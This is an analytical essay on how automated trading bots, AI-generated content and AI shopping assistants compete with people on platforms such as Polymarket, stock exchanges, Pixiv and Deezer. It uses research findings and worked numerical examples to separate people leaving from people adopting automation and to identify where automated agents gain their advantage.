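How much better programs do than people depends heavily on whether we compare them per account or per $100. *880 Bots, 9,702 Humans*, by 0xinsider, a site that tracks Polymarket traders, compares accounts that have traded in at least ten markets. We calculated the figures per account and per $100 below from its totals.

| Measure | Automated accounts | Human accounts | Ratio |
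|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 880 | 9,702 | |
| Total profit | $114 million | $129 million | 0.9 |
| Total traded | $16.6 billion | $19.6 billion | 0.8 |
| Profit per account | $129,500 | $13,300 | 9.7 |
| Amount traded per account | $18.9 million | $2.0 million | 9.3 |
| Profit per $100 traded | $0.69 | $0.66 | 1.04 |
| Median profit | $2,117 | –$2 | |

The site's own averages, $119,156 and $12,671, don't match its totals, but their ratio is still about nine, and using them gives a profit of 63 cents per $100 traded for both groups. So an automated account makes roughly nine times as much as a human one because it trades roughly nine times as much, while earning almost the same on each dollar traded.

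Selection depends on the growth factor of each type, which the share equation uses, rather than on either ratio. The growth factor depends on how much profit an operator makes on the money invested and then reinvests. Suppose a program and a person each start a month with $10,000. The program trades its money a hundred times over and makes 0.69% on each dollar traded, or $6,900. The person trades hers ten times over and makes 0.66%, or $660. If both leave their profits in the account, their growth factors are 1.69 and 1.066. If the money of all programs and people grew at these rates, programs' share of it would rise from 10% to 15% in one month.

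Now suppose the program started with $100,000 and also traded its money only ten times over. It would still make $6,900, about ten times as much as the person, and its profit per dollar traded would be the same as before. But its growth factor would be 1.069, and an automated share of 10% would rise only to 10.03%. 0xinsider doesn't report how much money the accounts hold, so we can't tell from its figures whether programs are taking over the market or simply belong to people with more money.

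The right measure also depends on whether we want to predict automated agents' share of the money or their share of accounts. Their share of the money depends on the group's total profit relative to its total capital, even if a few accounts earn nearly all of that profit. Their share of accounts depends more on how many survive and how many newcomers join, so the median account's profit is a better guide. The two measures can give opposite results on Polymarket, where the median very active account in Pew's sample lost money while the bots Bloomberg studied made $131 million as a group.

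A few automated accounts made most of the automated profit. The 45 that 0xinsider gives its top grade made about $106 million. The other 835 together made about $8 million according to the site's totals, but lost about $1 million according to its averages. Profits are just as concentrated among the human accounts, where the best 86 made about $132 million and the rest lost money overall. If the top 45 automated accounts reinvest, the automated share of the money can rise quickly, but selection then favours those 45 programs and their operators' capital, and automation in general may not be much of an advantage.

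### What the averages leave out

The sample also leaves out most of the losers. Traders on Polymarket bet against each other, so one trader's profit is another's loss, yet both of 0xinsider's groups made money. The corresponding losses must belong to accounts outside the sample, which covers about 10,600 of more than two million wallets and excludes accounts that closed before reaching ten markets. Suppose operators launch 1,000 programs, of which 900 lose $1,000 each and shut down within a week while the other 100 make $5,000 each. The survivors' average profit is $5,000, but the average across all 1,000 programs is a loss of $400. Leaving out losing accounts may help explain why 66% of the automated accounts in 0xinsider's sample are profitable when Bloomberg found that most bots lost money.

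Past winners may also be hard to copy. Akey and colleagues found that a trader's good month is only modestly predictive of another, and even this pattern may come from which traders remain in the sample. Jia (2026), in *Beyond Profit Rankings*, built a system that copied profitable wallets' trades as they happened, first with simulated orders and then with real money, and reports that it was difficult for a follower to profit from the wallets' past performance. If winners are hard to copy, imitation will spread automation more slowly than one would expect from their profits, although an operator can still grow by putting more money into a program that works.

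Profit per account is also misleading when one operator runs several wallets or several people share one. *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (2026) notes that this can happen. If an operator bets on both sides of a question from two wallets, one wallet wins and the other loses, but the operator roughly breaks even. Splitting an operator's profits across ten wallets also cuts profit per account by 90% without changing what the operator earns.

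These profit figures don't subtract running costs, such as servers, data and a programmer's time. A program that costs $200 a month would use up the median automated account's $2,117 profit in less than a year. An operator can spread that cost over many accounts, whereas a person who trades by hand spends hours on each one. Including costs could therefore widen the gap for large operators and close it for small ones.

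A single misclassified wallet can also change the result. The most profitable automated account in 0xinsider's data, Theo4, made $22.1 million in only 14 markets, which looks more like a person making a few very large bets than a program. (The site gives its win rate as 85.7% in one place and 37.5% in another.) Moving Theo4 to the human group would cut the ratio of profits per account from 9.7 to 6.7. Profit per $100 traded would fall to about 55 cents for programs and rise to about 77 cents for people, unless Theo4 traded billions of dollars in those 14 markets.

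The averages also combine subjects with very different results. In esports, automated accounts made $161,758 on average, while human accounts lost $5,590. In politics, both made money, with averages of $62,755 for automated accounts and $35,632 for human ones. People could therefore leave esports markets while continuing to do well in political ones.

A better comparison would follow every wallet that opened in a given month, including those that soon closed, and combine wallets with the same owner. It would then divide each owner's profit after costs by the money they had put in, separately for esports, politics and other subjects. Much of this data is in the ledger, but Polymarket or the traders would have to provide the owners' identities and costs.

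## Separating the replacement of people from adoption by people

A platform's automated share can rise because people leave, because people switch to automation, because new automated agents arrive, or because existing ones do more. Someone who leaves loses her earnings from the platform, while someone who switches may earn more than before.

### Splitting a rise into its causes

Suppose a platform has 1,000 accounts, 100 of them automated. Over a year, 300 people and 10 automated agents leave, 100 people switch to automation, and 50 people and 150 automated agents join. The automated share of accounts rises from 10% to 38.2%. We can apply these changes one at a time to see where the rise came from.

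| Step | People | Automated agents | Automated share | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the year | 900 | 100 | 10.0% | |
| Accounts leave | 600 | 90 | 13.0% | +3.0 |
| People switch | 500 | 190 | 27.5% | +14.5 |
| New accounts join | 550 | 340 | 38.2% | +10.7 |

People switching to automation explain about half of the rise in the automated share, and people leaving explain about a ninth, even though three times as many people left as switched. A switch raises the share more than a departure does because it adds an automated account as well as removing a human one. The split therefore explains why the share rose, but it is a poor measure of how many people lost out.

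The order of the steps also affects the result. If we start with the new accounts and end with the departures, departures contribute 9.0 points, switching 8.3 and entry 10.8. The 100 people who switch raise the share by 100 divided by the number of accounts at that moment, which is 14.5 points with 690 accounts and 8.3 points with 1,200. Departures raise the share by shrinking the total, which has a larger effect when there are already many agents. All three changes went on throughout the year, so either order is valid. Averaging over the six possible orders gives 6.3 points for departures, 10.9 for switching and 11.0 for entry. A platform with dated records could also repeat the calculation month by month, which would make the order matter less.

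Biologists make the same kind of split with the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970. It divides the change in a population's average trait into two parts:

change in average trait = covariance of growth factor and trait ÷ average growth factor + average of (growth factor × change in trait) ÷ average growth factor

Here the trait is 1 for an automated account and 0 for a human one, and the growth factor is 1 for an account that survives the year and 0 for one that closes. The first part, selection, is 0.021 ÷ 0.69, or 3.0 points. The second part, change within surviving accounts, is 0.1 ÷ 0.69, or 14.5 points. If nobody switches, only the first part remains, which matches the share equation's result.

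The basic equation assumes that every member of the new population descends from a member of the old one, so new accounts without such a parent need a third term. Some new accounts do have one. If operators already on the platform launched all 150 new agents as copies of their existing ones, those agents would count as descendants, and selection would contribute 18.6 points instead of 3.0.

Economists use similar methods to explain why an industry's productivity rises. Existing firms may improve, productive firms may gain market share, weak firms may close, or better ones may open. One common version compares closing firms with survivors at the start of the period, and new firms with survivors at the end. It gives the same 3.0, 14.5 and 10.7 points for our platform as the table.

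The economists' category of firms that gain market share corresponds to existing agents that expand their activity. A count of accounts does not capture this expansion. Suppose every account posts ten times a month, and then each of the 340 agents starts posting twenty times. The automated share of posts rises from 38% to 55%, although no account has opened, closed or switched.

Account records can also make adoption look like replacement. Suppose that 100 of the 300 people who left had opened 100 of the 150 new automated accounts. They switched, but the platform recorded 100 departures and 100 arrivals. When these people are counted as switching, departures contribute 1.4 points, switching 25.3 and entry 1.5. A platform that can't link accounts to their owners could therefore conclude that newcomers were driving people out when most of the change was adoption.

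Even with perfect records, the split doesn't show what caused the departures. A third of the people left, compared with a tenth of the agents, but many of those people might have left anyway. To find out, researchers would need to compare the market with a similar one that has few or no agents.

### Selection when nobody can adopt

An experimenter can rule out adoption by using agents that cannot adapt. In the simulated market described earlier, Pilgrim and colleagues replaced bankrupt AI agents with altered copies of profitable ones. No agent could change its own instructions or learn from its results, so a population could change only as agents left and new ones arrived. Accuracy still rose when wrong answers cost agents money, and it collapsed when only the length of their output cost them money.

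Accuracy fell because it depends on how much an agent writes. Across all 1,751 agents, those that wrote more answered more accurately (correlation 0.82). The market that charged for length removed agents that wrote a lot, including most of the accurate ones.

Such changes could come from rewording as well as from selection. A language model wrote each new agent's instructions by rewording a parent's, and it might tend to add advice about working carefully whichever parent it copied. Pilgrim and colleagues measured this bias with a control version, which they call neutral, that removed and copied agents at random. An agent's accuracy then didn't affect its chances of surviving or being copied, so any consistent change had to come from the rewording. In terms of the Price equation, the neutral version sets the first part to zero on average and leaves the second.

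The table gives averages over ten runs of each version.

| Version | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens per answer, first round | Tokens per answer, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine for wrong answers | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Neutral | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |
| Charge for each token | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |

Ten runs are too few to tell whether the rise in the neutral version was chance. If it was real, rewording alone could account for up to half of the improvement in the market that fined wrong answers. The true share is probably lower, because that market replaced only 0.74 agents a round, compared with two in the neutral version, so its instructions were reworded fewer times. In the market that charged for tokens, accuracy fell from 37% to 10% and ended 57 points below the neutral version's, so selection probably lowered accuracy by more than 27 points.

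Founders' lines can also die out by chance. In eight of the ten runs that charged for tokens, every agent at the end descended from a single founder. Strong selection probably caused this, but in the neutral version, random replacement alone left an average of only 6.7 of the 20 founders with any descendants. The loss of most of a platform's early participants is therefore weak evidence, by itself, that the survivors had an advantage.

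In this deliberately simple market, agents didn't trade, negotiate or set prices, and all ran on one language model. Pilgrim and colleagues chose some of the settings after a pilot, and they didn't test a market that priced both accuracy and length. We also can't infer from the experiment how quickly selection works in real markets, where operators rewrite programs that lose money.

### Did the image sellers leave or switch?

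Real platforms mix all these causes. In *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, Goldberg and Lam (2025) studied a large marketplace where businesses and journalists license stock images. In December 2022 the marketplace announced that it would accept AI-generated images, and it began doing so about six months later. (A person may choose and upload each of these images, so they needn't come from automated agents, but it is just as hard to distinguish people leaving from people adopting AI.) Because the marketplace still barred AI-generated images of brands, Goldberg and Lam treated each of 1,841 search keywords as a market and compared the markets open to AI with those closed to it.

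After the policy took effect, the open markets had 89% more active sellers each month and 119% more new images than they would have had without it. The number of sellers who posted images made without AI fell by 22%. Buyers gained because they had more variety and bought more. Goldberg and Lam estimate that sales rose by 39%, or 48% if we convert their estimate in the same way as the others. For this estimate, they assume that images sell in the month they appear. When they spread sales over later months, the rise was only about 13%. Sales of images made without AI fell by about a third under either assumption.

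The 22% fall that Goldberg and Lam describe as sellers leaving would also include sellers who switched entirely to AI, because the count covers only people who post images made without AI. According to Goldberg's remarks in Waikar (2025), *When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose*, some sellers did switch and may be selling more than before. Goldberg and Lam also found that images made without AI improved slightly, which they attribute to weaker sellers leaving, but the same improvement would occur if those sellers had switched to AI.

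The first six months after the announcement provide better evidence of departures. Over those months, the number of sellers posting any image, made with or without AI, fell by about 14%. Sellers switching to AI can't explain this drop, because they would still be counted if they kept posting. The missing sellers may have left for good, or they may have posted less often while they waited for the new policy.

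Settling the question requires following each seller who was there before the change. Kim, Jin and Lee (2026) did this in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, which covers Pixiv, a site for anime and manga art, before and after the popular image generator NovelAI launched in October 2022. Only about 0.5% of the illustrators already on the site later posted mostly AI images. Illustrators who joined after the launch posted 89.5% of all the AI content. The newcomers who mostly used AI uploaded about 15 images a month, while established illustrators uploaded fewer than two. The rise on Pixiv therefore came almost entirely from new illustrators joining and uploading so many images.

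Established illustrators also uploaded about 10% less than they would have without the launch. Kim and colleagues estimated this by comparing them with comic artists, who had less use for the generator because a comic's characters have to look the same in every panel. The 10% probably understates the loss because illustrators who stopped posting drop out of the data after their last post instead of counting as zero uploads. The adoption figure may also be too low. It leaves out illustrators who used AI only for sketches, and an established illustrator who opened a second account for AI images would count as a newcomer. The data end in March 2023, and more illustrators may have adopted AI since then as the tools improved.

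Ebooks on Amazon followed a different pattern. Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, found that monthly releases nearly tripled between 2022 and late 2025, and that a detector found AI-written text in more than half of the 2025 releases. Authors who had published before language models arrived released more books than before. The share of new books written without AI fell by more than half, but a later version of the paper, *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* (2026), adds that these established authors' total output of such books stayed stable. Their incomes may still have fallen if the new books took some of their readers. The new books were less popular on average, but Reimers and Waldfogel estimate that they made readers modestly better off.

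### When other people's adoption leaves little choice

Even a person who switches may have had little choice. In *Using the Tool That Replaces You*, Hasan (2026) interviewed 30 Bangladeshi freelancers on sites such as Upwork and Fiverr. Twenty-one said they used generative AI in their own work, sixteen said it was replacing freelance work, and thirteen said both. One said that clients offered her less because, they claimed, they could do the work with AI too. The claim was enough to lower the offer, whether or not it was true. Another said that freelancers used to have an informal rule against designing a logo for less than five dollars, but people now charged one, two or three. He blamed inexperienced freelancers first, then design templates and AI.

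Hasan calls this the *adoption bind*. Each worker adopts AI to keep up, but prices fall when competitors and clients use the same tools. Suppose a designer makes 20 logos a month by hand and sells them for $5 each, earning $100. If she alone adopts AI, she can make 40 logos and earn $180 after paying $20 for the subscription. If every designer then adopts it and the price falls to $2, she earns $60 after the subscription, less than she started with. Working by hand again would earn her only $40, so she keeps using AI. Her clients get more logos and pay $3 less for each.

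The interviews can't show how common this is. Only three participants directly described pressure on prices, and none said that their own use of AI had lowered their earnings. Hasan presents the bind as a proposition to test.

Other people's adoption doesn't always hurt those who don't adopt. Huang and Xiao (2026), in *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?*, simulated a car-rental market in which language models played 200 renters and six sellers. The sellers set their daily rate below cost and made up the difference with two fees. One was for returning the car without enough fuel, which a renter could avoid only by driving to a petrol station. The other was for a preselected optional extra, which an AI assistant could cancel online. Half the renters received an assistant, and Huang and Xiao tracked the spending of a fixed group that never received one.

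Economic theory suggests that people without assistants could end up worse off. The renters who pay the fees subsidise the low daily rate, so if many renters start to avoid a fee, sellers have to recover the money elsewhere and may raise the daily rate for everyone. People without assistants would then pay the higher rate as well as the fee. A version of the market that used fixed rules instead of language models predicted that this would cost them $3.60 a day.

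In the full simulation, sellers raised the daily rate by $4.40 but cut their fees. Renters with assistants saved $13.70 a day when sellers couldn't respond and $8.70 when they did. Across 30 simulated markets, renters without assistants paid $0.40 a day more, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. They paid the higher rate, but sellers charged them for the optional extra on far fewer rentals. The first ten markets showed an extra cost of $1.70 and the next twenty showed none, so stopping after ten would have given a different answer.

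Huang and Xiao also ran versions with different language models or rules in some of the roles, and the result depended on the sellers. People without assistants tended to do worst where fees had been high before the assistants arrived and sellers defended their income. In the version with the highest fees, these people paid $5.60 more a day, though this estimate was very uncertain. Where fees were already low, they tended to save money, and in one version they clearly did, by $4.70 a day.

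Real renters may be more exposed than the simulated ones, who opened the terms on 82.5% of days. Studies of actual shoppers found rates between 0.1% and 1%. In the version of the simulation with the highest fees, renters didn't read the terms. Some simulated sellers also allowed cancellation only by phone, which prevented most assistants from cancelling.

The effect on people without automation therefore depends on what happens to the price or the item they are competing for. They lose out when others use automation to book consulate appointments, because the number of slots is fixed, but they benefit when it leads sellers to drop a fee for everyone.

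Some people can't switch to using agents even when they need to. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between whether a person can get an agent at all, how good it is, and how many she can run. Cost, language and lack of skill keep some people from using one, and others refuse on principle. If public offices redesign their services around agents, these people could lose access to services they used to arrange themselves. The paper also describes how free public agents could help, for instance by filling in forms and claiming benefits for people who find the process too hard. But one agent may not be enough where success depends on how many a person runs. A visa applicant who buys a single booking program still competes with firms that run thousands of copies.

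A platform could find out how much of its users' adoption of automation is voluntary by tracking the earnings of people who keep working by hand and comparing them with the earnings of similar people in markets where automation has spread less. If the earnings of those who work by hand hold steady, the people who switched probably did so because it paid better. If they fall, some of those who switched were trying to limit a loss, and may be earning less than they did before anyone automated.

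## Finding the advantage: speed in financial markets

When automated agents earn more than people, we need to know why before choosing a rule to change it. Speed is a good place to start because stock exchanges record when each order arrives to within a millionth of a second, and their rules specify what the first order to arrive gets.

### How an exchange rewards the first to arrive

Most exchanges run a *limit order book*, a list of standing offers to buy or sell. Suppose the highest offer to buy a share is $9.99 and the lowest offer to sell is $10.01. An investor who wants to trade immediately can buy at $10.01 or sell at $9.99. The 2-cent gap is the *spread*. If the share is worth $10.00, a market maker that posts both prices earns a cent on each trade. Firms can post or cancel offers at any moment, and the exchange processes their messages one at a time, in the order they arrive.

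Budish, Cramton and Shim (2013), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, argued that this way of processing messages rewards speed even when nobody has private information. In their model, public news occasionally changes the share's value, and every firm sees the news at the same instant. Suppose good news raises the value from $10.00 to $10.10 while one firm is still offering to sell at the now stale price of $10.01. That firm sends a message to cancel its offer, and all the other fast firms send orders to buy at that price.

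With N equally fast firms, the exchange receives N messages at practically the same moment, and each is equally likely to be first. Only one of them would prevent the quoting firm's loss. If any of the other N − 1 arrives first, the firm loses 9 cents. The probability of that is (N − 1) ÷ N, or 80% with five firms. *Latency arbitrage* is profit from reacting first to public information, usually by trading against a price its owner has not yet updated.

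The market maker has to recover these losses from investors through the spread. Suppose that investors arrive 90 times an hour to buy or sell one share each, and that news moves the value by 10 cents, up or down, ten times an hour. Let h be half the spread in cents. The quoting firm collects 90h an hour from investors and loses 10 − h in four races out of five:

hourly profit from quoting = 90h − 10 × (10 − h) × 4/5

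Each of its rivals wins one race in five:

hourly profit from racing = 10 × (10 − h) × 1/5

If quoting paid better than racing, a rival would start quoting at a slightly narrower spread. If it paid worse, the quoting firm would stop and race instead. The spread therefore settles where the two profits are equal. Solving 90h = 10 × (10 − h) gives h = 1, which is the 2-cent spread we started with.

The number of firms doesn't affect the result. With more firms, the market maker loses more races, but it also gives up less by not racing, and the two effects cancel out. In general,

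investor arrivals × half the spread = news arrivals × loss on a stale price

Without the races, competition would push the spread in this model to zero, because nobody has private information and holding shares costs nothing. The races therefore account for all of the 90 cents an hour that investors pay.

The races also make large trades expensive. A firm that offers two shares at $10.01 loses twice as much when the price goes stale, but it earns no more from investors who each want one share. Market makers therefore offer fewer shares at their best price than they otherwise would.

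### Slow traders can break even

A slow trader can stay in this market despite losing every race. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) extended the model to include firms that are always too late to cancel. The table shows hourly profits in our example, before equipment costs, with five fast firms and a 2-cent spread.

| Trader | From investors | From races | Total |
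|---|---|---|---|
| Fast firm that quotes | 90 cents | −72 cents | 18 cents |
| Fast firm that races | 0 | 18 cents | 18 cents |
| Slow firm that quotes | 90 cents | −90 cents | 0 |

The slow firm loses 9 cents in each of ten races, and this 90-cent total equals what it collects from investors, so it breaks even. All five fast firms race against it, and each still makes 18 cents. A count of who posts prices might therefore show slow traders keeping their share even though fast firms make all the profit.

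Even a slow firm must post a new price promptly after each race, because it earns nothing from investors until it does. A person who looked away for several minutes would not break even.

### Why faster machines don't remove the prize

Competition usually shrinks an easy profit, but here the first firm to arrive still takes all of it. Suppose a slow firm is quoting and one of the five fast firms buys slightly better equipment. The upgraded firm now wins all ten races an hour and makes 90 cents instead of 18. Once its rivals buy the same equipment, each firm is back to 18 cents, minus the cost of the upgrade. All five would have been better off if nobody had upgraded, but each had a reason to upgrade whatever the others did.

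Cheaper equipment doesn't help investors either. If being fast costs 18 cents an hour, the market has room for five fast firms, and investors pay 90 cents an hour. If the cost falls to 9 cents, ten firms can take part, each winning half as often, and investors still pay 90 cents. *The Case for Frequent Batch Auctions* (Budish, 2023) concludes that investors ultimately pay for everything firms spend on speed.

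The firms have spent a lot on speed. In 2010, Spread Networks finished a cable between New York and Chicago that cut a message's round trip from 16 milliseconds (thousandths of a second) to 13, at an estimated cost of $300 million. Microwave links soon cut the round trip to 8.5 milliseconds.

Budish and colleagues tested whether investments in speed eliminate the profits that traders are competing for. They studied two financial products that track the same index of US shares, one traded in Chicago and the other in New York. When the price of one jumps, a trader can profit by trading the other before its price catches up. The median opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011, but the median profit per unit traded barely changed. They estimated that this pair of products was worth about $75 million a year to the fastest traders.

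### Measuring the races in London

Races are hard to see in ordinary exchange data, which list only the messages that changed the order book. A trader who arrives too late doesn't change the book, so the data include the winner's trade but not the losers' attempts. But the exchange sends each loser a failure message. Aquilina and colleagues obtained these messages from the London Stock Exchange through a legal request by Britain's financial regulator. Their data contained about 2.2 billion messages, covering 350 large companies over nine weeks in 2015.

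They counted a race when at least two participants tried to trade or cancel at the same price, at least one succeeded, and at least one failed. The messages also had to arrive too close together for the second to be a response to the first. The exchange typically took about 150 microseconds (millionths of a second) to process a message, and the fastest traders needed at least another 29 to react, so the window was usually around 200 microseconds.

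Shares in the 100 largest companies averaged 537 races a day each, or about one a minute. If messages had arrived at random, two that could have formed a race would have arrived within 200 microseconds of each other only about 1.4 times a day. The most common winning margin was 5 to 10 microseconds, while a blink lasts about 400,000 microseconds. In about 4% of races, the message that reached the exchange first lost because of small random delays in the exchange's system.

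Races took up 0.043 seconds of each share's trading day but accounted for 22% of trading by value. The average race was worth about £2. About a fifth of races had lost the winner money when Aquilina and colleagues valued the trade one second later.

Six firms accounted for 82% of race wins and more than 80% of race losses, so they were mainly racing each other. Slower traders outside the top six had posted the stale prices for 58% of the shares traded in races, but they did only about 20% of the buying and selling against stale prices.

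These slower firms behaved much like the slow firm in the model. They tried to cancel in only about 8% of the races over their own prices, compared with 35% for the top six. They also came close to breaking even. Measured against prices ten seconds later, trades at their posted prices lost 1.93 basis points (hundredths of a percent) in races and gained 0.15 outside them. Overall, they lost 0.30 basis points, or 30p on £10,000. Posting a price could still make sense for an investor who wanted to trade anyway, because accepting someone else's price cost about 3.2 basis points.

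### What the races cost investors

Aquilina and colleagues estimate that trading immediately would cost investors about 17% less without the races. They divided the profits from races by the spreads investors paid on trades outside races. Someone buying £10,000 of shares paid about £3.17 in spread and would have saved about 53p. This assumes that competition would make market makers pass the whole saving on to investors.

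The sums add up to about £60 million a year in Britain and, if other stock markets resemble London, about $5 billion a year worldwide. The worldwide figure excludes bonds, currencies and other assets that trade in similar ways. All the estimates depend heavily on how close together messages must be to count as a race.

| Messages must arrive within | Share of trading in races | Cut in trading costs without races | Worldwide value of races, 2018 |
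|---|---|---|---|
| 50 microseconds | 10% | 7% | $2.3 billion |
| About 200 microseconds (main estimate) | 21% | 17% | $4.8 billion |
| 3,000 microseconds | 44% | 42% | $8.4 billion |

The longest window includes firms that are quick but not among the fastest. It may also include some traders who were responding to the first trade rather than racing to make it.

Aquilina and colleagues estimate that the races were worth about $7 billion worldwide in 2020, with a range of $3.1 billion to $11.4 billion. They applied the relationships they had found in 2015 to 2020 trading, so the increase reflects heavy trading and large price swings during the pandemic and isn't evidence that the races themselves had changed. In 2023 Budish was still relying on the London data and urging other researchers to use the published code on other markets. The races could be worth considerably more or less today.

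### What investors gained from automation

In the early 2000s, people on trading floors and at desks still handled most financial trades. Programs have since replaced nearly all of them, and investors have benefited. Aquilina and colleagues acknowledge that trading costs clearly fell as markets moved from people to machines. Budish and colleagues argue that spreads are wider than they need to be, but they don't claim that spreads are wider than when people set them.

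A market maker can buy from one investor at ten o'clock and sell to another who arrives a minute later, so neither has to wait. A program that updates its prices quickly takes less risk, so it can offer a narrower spread. *Low Latency Trading on Macroeconomic Announcements* (2021) reviews evidence that fast traders also make prices more accurate. In one study it covers, Brogaard, Hendershott and Riordan found that high-frequency traders, whose programs trade within fractions of a second, tended to trade in the direction of lasting price changes and against temporary pricing errors.

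Trading costs seem to have fallen mostly between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, before the New York to Chicago cable and the microsecond races. Investors therefore probably gained more from automation in general than from the latest increases in speed, though the timing alone can't prove it. Budish and colleagues would keep the trading programs but have exchanges process orders in batches at short intervals, such as once a second.

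### AI buyers that take the first offer

Faster agents can also win where no rule rewards speed. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) describes a simulated market in which AI assistants bought restaurant meals and contractors' services for customers from businesses represented by other AI agents. Each assistant searched for suitable businesses, messaged them, received proposals and decided which business to pay. It was instructed to meet all the customer's requirements at the lowest price, and it could have waited to compare several proposals.

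The assistants chose the first proposal they received between 60% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and the type of business. OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose it every time in some tests. Bansal and colleagues describe a 10- to 30-fold advantage for businesses that respond first, but in the mildest case, GPT-4.1 chose the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13%. The more advanced models showed little preference for businesses at the top of the search results, so replying first mattered far more than search rank.

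Bansal and colleagues warn that businesses might respond by investing in faster replies instead of better service or lower prices, much as trading firms invested in cables. The experiment had no human sellers, but a restaurant owner who answers messages between customers would probably lose to a program that answers at once. We can't tell how much cheaper her offer would need to be to win, because the results compare proposals only by order of arrival.

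Taking early offers may also hurt buyers. When an assistant's search returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers' total benefit fell by 4% with GPT-4o and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect that assistants with more options contacted more unsuitable businesses and accepted poor offers that came early.

With a realistic search tool, assistants running on the leading companies' models still got better results for customers than picking the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes would have, because they could ask about things such as parking. All the customers and businesses were invented, and none of the agents learned from earlier purchases. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may compare offers more carefully. Having assistants wait a minute before choosing might remove much of the advantage without changing the marketplace's rules.

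### Testing for a speed advantage

A simple test for a speed advantage is whether the winner would change if the platform treated all requests arriving within the same second as simultaneous, then chose between them by price or at random. Adding exactly one second to every message would not test this, because the same message would still arrive first. *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation* (Budish, Lee and Shim, 2020) makes a similar distinction. An exchange can delay only the orders that might trade at a stale price, which gives the trader who posted that price a head start, or it can delay all orders and process them together.

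A platform can run a rough version of the test on its existing records by grouping requests by the second, choosing the winners again and counting how many change. In London, nearly every race could have a different winner, because the margins are small. On Polymarket, the results would probably change much less for the bots that Della Vedova studied, which typically bought more than eight days before a market settled. But old records can't show how participants would behave under a new rule, and they leave out people who had already given up.

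One second is also too short to test whether programs beat people through speed. If a program requests a consulate appointment in a fifth of a second and an applicant needs ten seconds, their requests will usually fall into different groups and the program will still win. A platform should also try a longer window, such as a minute. If the one-second window changes only which programs win, but the one-minute window gives people a larger share, speed is deciding both which programs win and whether programs beat people. If neither window helps people, the programs must have some other advantage, such as the ability to submit far more requests than a person can.

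## Finding the advantage: cheap output on content platforms

Programs can win through volume where speed doesn't decide the outcome. A musician might release ten songs a year, while someone with a song generator can make and upload that many in an afternoon. Most of the generated songs will never find an audience, but making them can still be profitable because each one costs almost nothing.

### When an unwanted song is worth publishing

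An operator keeps publishing as long as the expected income from one more item exceeds its cost. Reimers and Waldfogel use this entry condition in their study of ebooks, and it also applies to songs. If the cost falls far enough, operators have reason to publish songs that almost nobody will play.

Suppose a streaming service shares $100,000 a month among songs in proportion to their plays. Human musicians have 1,000 songs on the service, each with 100 plays, so each song earns $100. Operators then add 10,000 generated songs, which cost 5 cents each to make and get 0.3 plays each on average. The service now pays for 103,000 plays, at about 97 cents each.

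| | Human songs | Generated songs |
|---|---|---|
| Share of catalogue | 9% | 91% |
| Share of plays and income | 97.1% | 2.9% |
| Income per song | $97.09 | 29 cents |

The generated songs earn nearly six times what they cost, although at least 70% of them get no plays. They break even if one in 19 gets a single play, whereas a song that cost $50 to record needs 52 plays. Human musicians lose only 2.9% of their income.

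Because the generated songs are profitable, operators will add more. The effect on musicians depends on whether the extra songs attract extra plays. Suppose generated songs get 3,000 plays in total, however many there are. Operators keep adding songs until each earns only 5 cents, which happens at about 58,000 songs. Generated songs then make up 98% of the catalogue, but human musicians lose only 2.9% of their income. The operators make no profit, because they spend everything they earn on making songs.

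If each new song instead attracts another 0.3 plays, operators don't stop adding songs until they reach about 1.7 million. Human musicians then keep a sixth of the money, even though people play their songs as often as before. The generated share of the catalogue is at least 98% in both cases, so it is almost useless for measuring how much musicians have lost.

### Fake listeners on Deezer

Deezer's figures show a similar gap between supply and listening. According to Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026), the streaming service receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day. These tracks made up more than half of uploads on peak days in June 2026 but get only 1% to 3% of streams.

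Generated songs seem to have added to other uploads rather than replaced them. Deezer's *28% of all music delivered to streaming is now fully AI-generated* (2025) reports just over 30,000 generated tracks a day in September 2025, which implies about 77,000 other tracks a day. By June 2026 there were roughly 90,000 other tracks a day, though some of these may be generated songs that Deezer didn't detect.

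Deezer found that up to 85% of the streams of generated songs were fraudulent in 2025, compared with 8% of streams across its whole catalogue. Deezer (2026) noted in an earlier announcement that the rate varied from month to month, so 85% is the highest monthly figure. If the 85% rate applied to the 2026 figures, real listening to generated songs would be between 0.15% and 0.45% of all streams.

Fake listeners change the entry condition because an operator no longer needs anyone to like the songs. Suppose the operators in our example pay one cent a play for programs that play each generated song ten times. That adds 100,000 fake plays for $1,000. The table shows what happens if the service detects some of these plays and refuses to pay for them.

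| Fake plays detected | Operators' gain from faking, after costs | Human musicians' income |
|---|---|---|
| None | $46,800 | $49,300 |
| 90% | $7,600 | $88,500 |
| 99% | –$70 | $96,200 |

If the service detects none of the fake plays, musicians lose half their income instead of 2.9%. Even detecting 90% leaves the fraud very profitable. Faking stops being worthwhile only when

share of fake plays that escape detection × payment per play < cost of a fake play

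Real services pay far less than a dollar a play, so they can discourage fraud with a lower detection rate than this example requires.

Removing every generated song from Deezer would not end the fraud. Generated songs got at most 3% of streams, and at most 85% of those were fraudulent, which comes to about 2.6% of all streams. Since 8% of all streams were fraudulent, at least two thirds of the fraud involved songs that Deezer had not identified as generated.

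Deezer doesn't pay for streams it identifies as fraudulent, whether or not the song was generated. It also leaves generated songs out of its automatic recommendations and editors' playlists, which lowers their expected number of real plays. In July 2026 it announced that it would remove generated songs used for fraud and any that nobody had streamed for six months. Removing unplayed songs saves storage but probably does little to discourage operators, because those songs earned nothing and cost very little to replace.

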